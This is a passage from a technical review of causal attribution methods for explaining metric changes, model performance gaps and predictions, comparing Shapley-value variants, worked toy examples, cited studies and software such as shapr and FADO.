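That second order seems possible. The graph puts price before units, but it doesn't show whether the shop's pricing or its customers' behaviour changed first. Demand could easily have strengthened while the price was still 10. If mechanisms can change independently, they can change in any order, so putting the upstream one first is a convention. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues offer both an average over orders and a single causes-first order, and treat the choice as practical. The average accounts for interactions between changes, while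 the single order needs far fewer calculations.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the 2026 method's estimate is unbiased, and in simulations with 100 observations per period it came closest to the truth when both price and demand changed. But the proof and the simulations both define the true credit as the causes-first credit, so they show that the method estimates this quantity well, not that it is the right quantity to estimate. When only price changed, the choice of order made no difference, and the two causal methods were both close to the truth, while the metric tree wrongly assigned credit to units.

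The method now runs on more than 130 metrics. In an example with two years of daily data from one vendor and two added arrows, it took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the 2021 method. It covers only metrics that are arithmetic functions of other metrics, but Zhou and colleagues say these make up over 95% of the metrics they meet in practice. Nobody knows the right answer for the real vendors, so the method's accuracy on their data is untested.

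### Why did the model get worse?

The average being explained can also be a model's error. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) replaces mechanisms from the setting where a model was trained with those from the setting where people use it, and records how the error changes. To estimate the error under a mixture of mechanisms from both settings, it reweights the records from the training setting to resemble data from that mixture. The weights come from classifiers trained to tell the two settings' records apart.

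These credits depend on the model as well as the data. A large shift gets no credit if it doesn't affect the model's error, and a shift that reduces the error gets negative credit. As with causal Shapley values, a variable that the model never uses can get credit, and the direction of causation matters. If a model predicts a disease from a symptom and the disease becomes more common, the credit should go to the disease. If the input is instead a cause of the disease, such as smoking, and smoking becomes more common, the credit should go to smoking, even if the error rises by the same amount.

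Zhang and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from Midwestern hospitals and tested it on patients from the South, assuming that only 250 Southern records were available. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew that age had shifted. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

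Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining the model closed 36.6% of the performance gap, and worked better than retraining on the combined data or on the Southern records alone. This is good evidence that the method had found a real problem, but weaker evidence for the 29.5% figure, because retraining changes the model as well as the age distribution.

A second test altered between one and six of the nine mechanisms behind a set of artificial face images. On average, the method identified 72% to 100% of the altered mechanisms, depending on how many were altered. Some alterations may not have affected the model's accuracy, so a perfect score may not always have been possible.

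*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. Performance was measured with the Dice score, which is the overlap between two outlines. The table shows how much of the change in that score the method attributed to each mechanism.

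| | Annotation | Image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| New centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The averages point to the expected cause in both experiments, but the spreads are larger than the averages, so the method could easily mislead in a single case. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the method attributed some of the change to image acquisition in the first experiment because annotators may have labelled different sets of patients. With so few patients, estimation error could also produce this result.

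### Too little data

Even if a mechanism hasn't changed, two samples will give slightly different estimates of it, and the method will count that difference as a change in the mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore suggest labeling each record with its period and testing whether a variable still depends on the label once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they pool the two periods and give the mechanism zero credit. With little data, the test may miss real changes, which then get zero credit.

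The amount of data needed depends on how much one assumes. Budhathoki and colleagues simulated mechanisms that shifted by 1 to 5 units. With 500 observations and linear regression, which was the correct form, the errors in all the credits added up to 0.29 on average. Boosted trees, which don't assume a form, were less accurate. In a four-variable simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the 2021 method ranked the causes correctly with 100 observations per period but not with 30.

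Reweighting can need much more data. Zhang and colleagues tested their estimates in a simple case where the correct credit for one mechanism was 0.169. With 1,000 samples, the mean squared error was 0.031, so the typical error was about 0.18, larger than the credit itself. The typical error was still about 0.12 with 10,000 samples and about 0.04 with 50,000.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine reweighting with regression, so only one of the two has to be correct for each mechanism. In their simulations, the combined estimate stayed accurate when either the reweighting or the regression was wrong. But neither method can replace missing data. If the shop had never charged 12 before, the estimate of 80 units at that price would be an extrapolation.

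### Unmeasured causes and broken records

An unmeasured variable that affects only the target, as work experience may in the wage study, makes the attribution vague but not wrong. An unmeasured cause of both the target and another variable is a more serious problem.

Suppose demand, which nobody records, drives both a shop's sales and the clicks on its adverts, while the clicks have no effect on sales. Sales equal demand, and clicks equal demand plus independent random noise with the same variance. In the old data, each extra click therefore goes with half an extra sale on average. Average demand then rises by 10, and so do average clicks and sales. An analyst whose causal graph has an arrow from clicks to sales will attribute 5 of the 10 extra sales to clicks and the other 5 to a change in the mechanism that generates sales, although the rise in demand caused all 10.

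The way a system records its data can also change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a fault in the data pipeline replaces real figures with zeros, which has no effect on whether customers leave.

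One experiment used reweighting to estimate a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, without knowing which customers had left. The average error was 0.01 when customers had actually listened less. When a fault had set half of the listening figures to zero, the average error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that the score hadn't changed. A method that assumes a recording fault had errors of 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change.

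*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) treats such a fault as a change in a separate mechanism, the one that turns raw data into features. This works only if engineers can observe that mechanism, for example by logging whether each customer's record was matched to their listening history. Leest and colleagues simulated faults in real datasets and found that modelling population changes separately from faults in data recording generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

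## Does an explanation of a model say what causes the outcome?

The music service's model treats a zero in the listening data the same way whether a customer stopped listening or the pipeline failed, although only the first makes the customer more likely to leave. Even when every record is correct, the features a model relies on can differ from the causes of the outcome. A good model uses whatever helps it predict, and some very helpful features have no effect on the outcome.

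### Features that help without causing anything

Suppose a depot wants to estimate the weight of each lorry's load from x₁, the weighbridge reading for the loaded lorry, and x₂, the weight of the empty lorry. If y is the weight of the load and d is the weight of the lorry, both in tonnes above or below average, then x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ therefore predicts the load perfectly.

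Take a lorry with y = 2 and d = 3. The model receives 5 and 3 and predicts 2, compared with an average of 0. Because the model is linear, the marginal values are 5 and −3. The conditional values also depend on how y and d vary. If y and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then on average half of any excess reading comes from the load. The expected prediction is then 2.5 given x₁ alone, 0 given x₂ alone, and 2 given both, so the conditional values are 2.25 and −0.25.

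Yet changing either feature, by tampering with the weighbridge display or moving the cargo to a heavier lorry, would not change the load. The model should still use x₂, because without it the best available prediction is x₁/2, which leaves half of the load's variance unexplained.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor because it helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. Published definitions of suppressors partly contradict one another, so *cc-Shapley* uses the causal graph to define them as features linked to the outcome by a path that contains a common effect. Here the path is load → reading ← empty weight.

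Across all lorries, empty weight is unrelated to load. But among lorries with a reading of 5, each extra tonne of empty weight means a tonne less of load. Conditioning on the reading, which is a common effect of empty weight and load, has created an association between them. This is usually called collider bias, because a common effect is also known as a "collider".

The same paper gives a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Diabetes adds 40 points to the glucose reading, each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and there is some random noise. The chance of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate. But given a reading of 130, the chance according to the paper's formula is 57% after a breakfast with 50 units of carbohydrate and 5% after one with 70. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading, which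 makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Conditional Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts negative credit, and a careless reader could conclude that patients should eat more.

### If only the model is in question

None of this is a fault if the explanation is only used to understand the model. The marginal value of −3 is correct because the program does subtract the lorry's weight. If a clerk typed 4 instead of 3, the prediction would fall by a tonne, and a credit of zero would mislead an engineer looking for the error. Likewise, a diagnostic model should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, because otherwise it would diagnose diabetes in people who had merely eaten.

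On this view, which also underlies the argument for marginal values, an explanation of a program doesn't have to reflect the world outside it. That seems right if the reader only wants to understand the program. But people often use explanations to judge whether a model is sensible, by comparing the credits with what they know about the world. A doctor who sees negative credit for breakfast may conclude that a good model is broken. Researchers studying diabetes may make a worse mistake and take the credits as evidence of what causes it.

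Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADO* that using marginal values amounts to assuming a flat causal graph, with no arrows between features. This doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, whose graph describes the input fields of a program. A flat graph is correct for those fields because they don't affect one another, even though the real features usually do.

A flat graph is not quite enough either. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a full set of conditions. Suppose the model correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of features. Its marginal Shapley values then describe effects on the real outcome if no feature causes another, the outcome causes no feature, and no hidden cause affects both a feature and the outcome. The depot example breaks the first two conditions because both the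 lorry and the load affect the reading.

Flaxman and colleagues use small simulated systems to show how much a model's explanation can differ from the true causal effects. They generated 50 versions of each of five causal graphs, trained a tree-based model on each version, and explained the model with SHAP. In the table below, the true effect is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, caused by moving the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. The SHAP column uses a different scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

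| Feature | True effect | SHAP importance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| First cause in a chain, X₁ → X₂ → Y | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Second cause in the same chain | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Shares an observed common cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 |
| Common effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.53 |

A direct cause of the outcome and an effect of it have the same importance, while the first cause in the chain has almost none. All six figures reasonably describe what the model uses.

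Their example with real data is starker. They took a randomized experiment in e-mail marketing, where the outcome was whether a customer visited a website, and added a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature. SHAP ranked the copy first, with an importance of 3.67 compared with 0.13 for the next feature. This would alert an engineer that the answer had leaked into the data, but it says nothing about what brings customers to the website. (FADO's own learned estimator, which is meant to find causal effects, also gave the copy a large one.)

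### Dividing the real outcome

The direct remedy is to divide the expected real outcome under interventions, E[Y | do(K = k)], instead of the prediction. Do-Shapley values, explained in the first section, do this. Jung and colleagues motivate them with a video streaming company that wants to know why customers stay. It records nine features, including sales calls, discounts, monthly usage and reported bugs, many of which influence one another. The company can't find out how customers would respond to a different number of discounts just by changing an input, as it could with a model's prediction.

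Jung and colleagues start from four conditions that they want causal contributions to meet:

- Perfect assignment: the credits add up to the expected outcome when all the variables are set to their values, measured from the average outcome.
- Causal irrelevance: a variable gets no credit if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else one sets.
- Causal symmetry: two variables get equal credit if setting either one has the same effect on the outcome, whatever else one sets.
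- Causal approximation: the credits of any group of variables, added together, approximate the expected outcome when somebody sets just that group. "Approximate" means a weighted least-squares fit over all groups.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only contributions that meet all four conditions. The theorem only appears to answer Sundararajan and Najmi's complaint that every value function has its own unique Shapley values. Jung and colleagues do not fix a value function in advance, but all four conditions already concern the effects of setting variables. The theorem therefore shows what follows from asking about interventions, but it is no reason to ask about them for someone who wants to know what they can learn from a feature.

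Causal symmetry also assumes a particular view of credit. If X₂ only copies X₁ and passes the value on to the outcome, setting either variable has the same effect, so the condition requires them to share credit equally. Anyone who thinks the copy adds nothing will reject that requirement. Jung and colleagues note that intrinsic causal contributions, which would give X₂ no credit, violate causal symmetry.

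In their simulations, the choice between conditional and do-Shapley values could nearly reverse the ranking of the variables. The outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise. The rank correlation between the conditional values and the true do-Shapley values was 0.52 when none of the three variables influenced another, and −0.74 in a graph where they did influence one another and there were no hidden causes. Because do-Shapley values are the correct answer here by definition, these figures measure disagreement between the two methods, not error.

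In the depot example, both do-Shapley values are zero because intervening on the weighbridge or the lorry doesn't change the load. The causal Shapley values are 3.5 and −1.5 because, although they account for the empty weight's effect on the reading, they still divide up the model's prediction.

### Setting the context but observing the feature

Zero for everything is the right answer to a question about causes and a useless one for diagnosis. Diabetes raises glucose, and glucose does not cause diabetes in the breakfast example, so do-Shapley values give the glucose reading no credit. According to *cc-Shapley*, intervening on every feature removes too much of the association. Its own proposal is to intervene only on the other features, which it calls the context. The contribution of feature j in a context S is

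E[Y | Xⱼ = xⱼ, do(S = s)] − E[Y | do(S = s)]

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over all contexts with Shapley's usual weights. The feature of interest is something one observes, so it can get credit for being a sign of the outcome. The context is something one sets. A common effect that somebody has set no longer depends on its causes, so it can't create an association between them.

In the depot, suppose somebody overwrites the weighbridge reading with 5. The reading then has no connection to the load, and learning the empty weight reveals nothing about the load, so x₂ gets zero. Now suppose somebody chooses a lorry whose empty weight is 3 tonnes above average and the weighbridge shows 5, so the load must be 2. A reading of 5 on its own suggests a load of 2.5, so x₁ gets the average of the two figures, 2.25. This credits the reading with the usefulness of knowing the empty weight,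 which corrects it.

| | Reading, x₁ | Empty weight, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Conditional | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Causal, for the prediction | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Do-Shapley, for the load | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

The credits in the last row don't add up to 2. The method treats each feature in turn as observed and the others as set, so the credits don't divide the total of a single game. The paper treats this as a tradeoff for removing collider bias, and proves that a feature gets zero credit whenever the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

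A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to look at each feature alone, as some earlier work recommends. But this misses features that are informative only together, such as the two inputs of an XOR function. (The paper illustrates the point with the product of two random bits, which doesn't quite work, because each bit alone already says something about the product.)

The paper tests the method on three further sets of data. One consists of 3,000 random linear models, each with eight features and an outcome. For each model, the paper compares the regression coefficient of one feature before and after adding a second feature as context. Where the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it left the coefficient unchanged. These results didn't require knowing the causal graphs beforehand, because an algorithm inferred them from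 the data, but the simulated noise was of a kind that suits such algorithms.

In the second test, an association reversed. The simulated patients have a body mass index (BMI) and two blood sugar measurements. BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise the measurements. On its own, a high BMI goes with more diabetes, but its conditional Shapley values are negative. As with breakfast, a high BMI helps to explain high blood sugar and so makes diabetes less likely given the measurements. Its cc-Shapley values are positive. They equal the association between BMI and diabetes when the measurements are ignored, because neither measurement influences BMI or diabetes.

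The third data set has real measurements of proteins in cells, sorted into low, medium and high, with a causal graph from earlier biological research. The task was to predict the protein PKA from seven others. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA. PKC's conditional values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association. For another protein, P38, many high readings had negative conditional values, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the simple association.

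This is weaker evidence than the two simulations because nobody knows the right credit for these proteins, and the credits came from a causal model fitted to the data, not directly from the cells. Agreement with the simple association is not a reliable test either, since a hidden common cause can produce that association.

The cc-Shapley method separates features that are signs of the outcome from features that only help interpret those signs. Even with a correct graph, a cc-Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing a feature. A barometer would get credit for a storm, and the weighbridge reading gets 2.25 although it has no effect on the cargo.

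### What would have happened in this case

Do-Shapley values describe what an intervention does on average, but someone asking why an event happened already knows how it turned out. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, build that knowledge into the value function. They call it the natural total effect, and calculate it for a group of variables as follows:

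1. Take the actual case and keep its noise terms, the circumstances that the variables do not record.
2. Draw another case at random, give the variables in the group their values from that case, and work out what the outcome would have been.
3. Subtract this from the actual outcome.
4. Average over the random draws, and over all noise values that fit what one observed.

Counterfactual Shapley values are the Shapley values of this game. If there is a single yes-or-no cause and it was present when the outcome occurred, its credit equals the probability that the cause is absent in a random case times the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without it.

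In the job-training example, if training never prevents anyone from finding a job, 310 of the 360 enrollees with jobs would have found one anyway. The chance that an enrollee with a job needed the training is therefore 50/360, or 14%. Half the population does not enrol, so enrolment's credit is half of that, or 7 points. Its credit was 17 points for the model's prediction and 5 points under the do-Shapley value.

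### Three requirements

Lee and colleagues compare attribution methods by three requirements. The first, admissibility, is that a variable must get zero credit if it could not have affected the outcome in any circumstances that fit the observed facts. Suppose that smiling sometimes opens a person's mouth but never closes it. Half of all people smile, and mouths are open in 50% of people who smile and 10% of people who don't, or 30% overall. For a smiling person with a closed mouth, the do-Shapley value of smiling is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. But that person's mouth would still have been closed without the smile, so the counterfactual value is zero.

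The second requirement, explanatory power, is that a method must give a variable some credit whenever any admissible method could. This rules out giving every variable zero, which would satisfy admissibility. The natural total effect therefore covers groups of variables. If it is raining while the sprinkler is on, removing either one alone leaves the grass wet, so only changing both reveals a cause. If rain and sprinkler each occur independently half the time, each gets a credit of 1/8.

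The third requirement, normality, formalizes the norm theory that Heskes and colleagues cited. If two causes have the same positive effect, the rarer one must get more credit. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, with lightning present in 1% of cases and oxygen in 99%. The counterfactual Shapley values are 0.985 for lightning and 0.005 for oxygen.

Counterfactual Shapley values meet all three requirements, though they meet the second only in a weak form, because positive and negative effects can occasionally cancel. Lee and colleagues find no earlier method that meets all three. They judge that conditional, marginal, causal and do-Shapley values fail admissibility. Theories of actual causation, which define when one event caused another, meet the first two requirements in their judgment but not normality. The requirements and the method come from the same paper, so the fit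 is not surprising. Admissibility has the strongest independent appeal of the three requirements.

### Digits and smiles

Two experiments with images test whether the differences matter in practice. In one, the images show handwritten digits in colours correlated with the digit, except for zeros, which are always white, so changing their hue has no visible effect. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on the colour images and another, which cannot respond to hue, on grey versions of them.

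Conditional values were identical for the two classifiers. Do-Shapley values for hue were correctly zero for the grey classifier, but they were nonzero for the colour classifier even when the digit was a white 0. Counterfactual values for hue were zero for the grey classifier. For the colour classifier, the data allowed only a range of possible values. That range always included zero for white 0s, which is a weaker result than a value of exactly zero.

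The other experiment used photographs of faces and two classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling people are more likely to have open mouths, so an ordinary classifier may rely on the smile. The second classifier learned from data reweighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. For a photograph of a smiling actor with his mouth closed, the smile's conditional and do-Shapley values were positive under both classifiers. Its counterfactual value was positive for the ordinary classifier but indistinguishable from zero for the second.

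Lee and colleagues repeated this on 20 photographs for each combination of smiling or not smiling and open or closed mouth. When a person was smiling or had an open mouth, but not both, only the counterfactual values clearly separated the classifiers. In both experiments, the researchers judged correctness by what they expected each classifier to do, and in the second they also assumed that a smile never closes a mouth. The results are encouraging for the method, but nobody independently measured how much each classifier relied on smiles.

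### The price of asking about one case

Such assumptions are hard to avoid. Lee and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no variables, we can learn nothing about any counterfactual Shapley value from observational data alone. Experiments help, but often not enough to determine the value. In the job-training example, suppose we know everyone's motivation and the exact success rates with and without training. If training could prevent some people from finding a job while helping others, the credit for the person who enrolled and found work could be anywhere from 7 to 22 points. The figure of 7 came from assuming that training harms nobody.

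Counterfactual values can also credit something that played no part in the event. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women outright. Alice has a poor credit score, but the bank rejects her without looking at it. Her gender seems to be the obvious reason. Yet she would still have been rejected if only her gender had been different, because she would have failed the credit check, or if only her score had been different, because the bank would not have looked at it.

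This case has the same structure as the rain and sprinkler example. If half of all applicants are men and half have good scores, independently of each other, gender and credit score each get a counterfactual Shapley value of 1/8. The paper's method instead varies gender while holding fixed the fact that Alice never failed a check, and so identifies gender as the cause. Adding the failed check as a third variable also shifts the counterfactual Shapley values toward gender, which then gets 1/6, while the score and the check get 1/24 each. An analyst whose data leave out the check would blame Alice's credit score as much as her gender.

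## How are causal attributions computed, and what if the causal graph is wrong?

Alice's case depended on one variable that was missing from the data. Even with every variable and the right causal graph, an analyst faces two obstacles. First, computing Shapley values requires a value for every set of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets, which means 128 sets for the seven features of the bicycle-rental model and about a million for 20 features. Second, each causal value is an average under an intervention that usually nobody carried out, so the analyst has to infer it from observational data.

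To reduce the number of sets, most software evaluates a random sample of sets or orders and estimates the credits from it. Jullum and colleagues describe experiments in which a better choice and weighting of the sets matched the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many sets. But sampling does not supply the missing interventions.

### When ordinary records are enough

An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the observed data determine it. More exactly, any two causal models with the same graph that produce the same data must also give the same effect. The graph has to show where hidden common causes exist, but the equations can take any form.

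Parafita and colleagues give a case that works. Age influences people's education, and it also affects their salary in other ways. The average salary if everyone had education e is

E[Y | do(E = e)] = Σₐ P(A = a) × E[Y | E = e, A = a]

The formula takes the average salary at that level of education within each age group, then averages these values, weighting each age group by its share of the whole population. The right-hand side involves no intervention, so ordinary records are enough to compute it. The job-training example used the same formula, with motivation in place of age.

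*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no number of records of X and Y is enough to determine how X affects Y. A hidden variable U, which averages zero, affects both X and Y, and X always equals U. In one model Y = X − U + noise, and in the other Y is only noise. Since X − U is zero in every record, the two models produce identical data. But if somebody sets X to 3, Y averages 3 in the first model and 0 in the second.

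Do-Shapley values average over interventions on many sets of features. Witter and colleagues prove that checking each feature on its own for identifiability is enough to cover every set, so 20 features need only 20 checks. Earlier software tested each set as it came up, and a failure late in the run made all the previous work useless.

### Features in ordered groups

Heskes and colleagues avoid the identifiability question by asking the user for a simpler kind of graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the members of each group share hidden common causes (a confounded group) or influence one another (an interacting group). As in the two-feature examples, setting one member shifts the others only in an interacting group.

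With K for the known features and M for the missing ones, as before, P(M | do(K = k)) is then a product with one factor per group:

- confounded group: P(missing members | earlier groups)
- interacting group: P(missing members | earlier groups, known members of the same group)

The formula contains only ordinary conditional distributions, which one can estimate from data, because it assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups. If a hidden cause does link them, the formula still returns a number, but an incorrect one.

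Take a model with three features. Season comes first, and temperature and humidity form the second group. The model predicts rentals, in hundreds, by adding 10 for summer and 20 for warmth and subtracting 10 if the day is humid. To find the value when only the temperature is known, and is warm, the software proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a season from its overall distribution, which is half summer and half winter. The temperature plays no part, because the season comes before it.
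2. Draw the humidity. If the group is interacting, use only warm days in the drawn season. Suppose 40% of warm summer days and 10% of warm winter days are humid. If the group is confounded, use all days in that season, of which 45% are humid in summer and 55% in winter.
3. Run the model on the drawn season, the warm temperature and the drawn humidity.
4. Repeat this many times and average the predictions.

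The average is 22.5 if the group is interacting and 20 if it is confounded. The conditional rule would give 25.3 because it treats warmth as evidence of summer (again assuming that 90% of warm days are summer days).

Half of these draws combine warmth with winter, although only one warm day in ten falls in winter. Computing causal values therefore also involves running the model on unusual inputs, which is the main objection to marginal values. In addition, the humidity of warm winter days has to come from few records.

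Heskes and colleagues' pseudocode draws the missing features in a confounded group independently of one another, but their formula requires drawing them jointly. Two features with a hidden common cause stay correlated when neither has been set by intervention.

### What the shapr package supports

The original code for causal Shapley values assumed that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The shapr package for R has removed this restriction. Olsen explains that it can compute causal values with any of its methods that fill in missing features by sampling, including those based on decision trees, neural networks and categorical data. Its regression-based methods, which predict the average output directly instead of sampling, work only for conditional values, whether symmetric or asymmetric.

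Version 1.0.8, which Jullum and colleagues described in 2025, offers marginal values and both symmetric and asymmetric versions of conditional and causal values. The user supplies the ordered groups of features and specifies whether there is confounding in each group. For the rental data, whose seven features are in groups of one, two and four, asymmetric values need only 20 of the 128 possible feature sets.

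Causal values can take much longer to compute than conditional ones, because the software samples group by group and may estimate the same distribution several times. Olsen's computation of conditional values for 144 days of rentals took 34 seconds with the tree-based method and 7 seconds with the Gaussian one. Jullum and colleagues recommend the faster methods when running time matters. A Python version, shaprpy, also supports causal and asymmetric values, but it is less mature and cannot yet run calculations in parallel.

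### One causal model for every set

Do-Shapley values allow a more detailed graph, including some hidden common causes. The original approach derives a separate formula for each set of features and trains separate models to estimate each formula's terms, so it is impractical for more than a few variables.

Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model, with the given graph, to reproduce the observed data. To find the value of any set of features, they fix those features in the trained model, simulate the rest and average the outcome. The trained model's equations and noise may differ from the real ones, but this doesn't change identifiable effects, which by definition are the same in every model that has the right graph and fits the data.

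They tested this on 30 simulated datasets where the correct credits were known. Flexible neural models came close to the true credits, and a linear model did worse. The better a model reproduced the data, the more accurate its credits were. However, all the models had the correct graph, so the test does not show that a good fit indicates accurate credits when the graph is uncertain.

Many sets are also redundant. In the chain A → B → Y, setting both A and B has the same effect on Y as setting B alone, because B blocks the only route from A. Parafita and colleagues reduce each set to the members that still affect the outcome and reuse values already calculated. In random graphs of up to 20 features with one in ten possible arrows present, this removed about 90% of the evaluations.

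The saving was smaller with 100 features, where the random orders can reach only a tiny fraction of the sets. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 21 minutes, compared with 25 minutes when the software reused results only for sets that repeated exactly. The average error was 0.0003, though the simulated equations were linear, which made them easy to learn.

Witter and colleagues go further and find every group of equivalent sets in advance. A chain of 20 features has 1,048,576 sets but only 21 different values, because the value depends only on which feature in the set comes last in the chain. Their algorithm evaluates each distinct value once and weights it by the sets that share it, which gives the exact Shapley values. If there are too many distinct values to evaluate in the available time, the algorithm still avoids repeating any.

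On 156 real datasets, the number of distinct values was often far below 2ⁿ. Once the algorithm had evaluated them all, its error fell to the computer's rounding error, while the standard methods still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations. These errors are distances from the exact credits for a given graph. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data, treated them as true, and left the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

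Merging equivalent sets of features helps less when explaining a trained model than when explaining a real outcome. If a model reads all its features, each one has a direct arrow to the prediction, and no other feature can block that arrow, so no two sets are equivalent. For asymmetric values, *Beyond Shapley* (2026) instead merges equivalent orders of the features. This leaves few groups of orders when the causal graph is a shallow tree, but the number can still grow exponentially when the tree is deep.

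### Estimating effects without a graph

Unlike all these algorithms, FADO, an estimator built by Flaxman and colleagues, doesn't need somebody to supply the graph. They generated synthetic tables from 11 families of causal models, where they could calculate the true effects, and trained a neural network to predict those effects from the table alone. Given a new table, the network estimates each feature's effect on the outcome in standard deviations. These are separate effects, so they don't add up to a prediction as Shapley values do.

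The network cannot recover effects that the data do not identify. At best, it learns the average effect across all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by how common they were in training. If two such models are equally weighted, and a feature has an effect of 1 in one and 0 in the other, the best estimate is 0.5, which is wrong in both. The estimates are therefore reliable only if the real system resembles the families of causal models used in training and the data determine the effects within those families.

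Flaxman and colleagues compared FADO with several algorithms that learn a graph from data and then calculate the effects from it. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects in 500 simulated five-feature systems of each kind.

| | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, other noise | Polynomial | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
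| GES | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| NOTEARS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| FCI | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM was almost perfect when its assumptions held, namely linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. It did much worse with Gaussian noise, which removes the asymmetry it uses to tell cause from effect. The other four graph-learning algorithms did worse in every column than each feature's plain correlation with the outcome. Basing a causal attribution on a learned graph may therefore give worse results than using no graph.

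FADO led partly because the simulated test systems came from the same families as its training data. Its results on real records were more mixed. Flaxman and colleagues took features from a real study, simulated outcomes, and added decoy features with no effect. FADO correctly assigned almost no effect to decoys that were pure noise, but it assigned effects of 0.18 to 0.53 to decoys that were correlated with a true cause. Ordinary regression assigned those correlated decoys effects of about 0.01.

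On 124 randomized trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for a network designed for that task. This is a fairly easy test, because the benchmark in a randomized trial can be calculated as the difference between the two groups' averages. In the e-mail marketing experiment, FADO estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, which was too low. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and for separating causes from non-causes, not for measuring the size of an effect.

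### One reversed arrow

In the toy rental model from the first section, the attributions depend heavily on the direction of a single arrow. The table shows how many of the 15 points for a warm summer day are attributed to season and to temperature when the analyst draws the arrow correctly and when the analyst reverses it.

| | Season → temperature | Temperature → season |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
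| Conditional | 7 and 8 | 7 and 8 |
| Symmetric causal | 9 and 6 | 3 and 12 |
| Asymmetric causal | 13 and 2 | 1 and 14 |

Reversing the arrow moves 6 points from season to temperature under the symmetric causal rule and 12 under the asymmetric one. It also changes which feature ranks first. The correct direction is obvious for season and temperature, but it is easy to get wrong for obesity and sleep apnoea, or for two measurements from the same server.

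The data give no warning either, because a causal model trained with the wrong arrow would fit them just as well.

### Tests with damaged graphs

Michiels and colleagues tested Causal Integrated Gradients on deliberately altered graphs, removing, adding or reversing 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows. They refitted the equations after adding or reversing arrows. Removing or reversing arrows made the attributions considerably worse, while adding false ones had little effect. In the simulated gene network, altering arrows among genes not involved in cell development did not affect the search for important regulators.

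The difference arises because fitting can give a cause with a false arrow almost no weight, but the equation cannot use a cause whose arrow is missing. In the rental example, leaving out the arrow from season to temperature would change the symmetric causal credits of 9 and 6 to the marginal credits of 5 and 10.

An analyst who is sure of the causal order but not of a particular arrow should usually include the arrow. This advice does not apply to asymmetric values, where even an arrow of zero strength can change how credit is divided. It also requires enough data to estimate the extra weights.

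*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) examines a method that, like asymmetric values, depends on which features may come before others. On census data, its credits changed when a detailed graph of 12 variables and 26 arrows replaced a rough ordering. The paper also proposes a test that deletes or adds arrows and measures how much the credits change. Only 12 of the 26 possible deletions count as effective, presumably because the rest of the graph already implies the order given by each of the other 14 arrows. The paper notes that a method whose credits never changed with the graph would be no better, because it would ignore the causal information.

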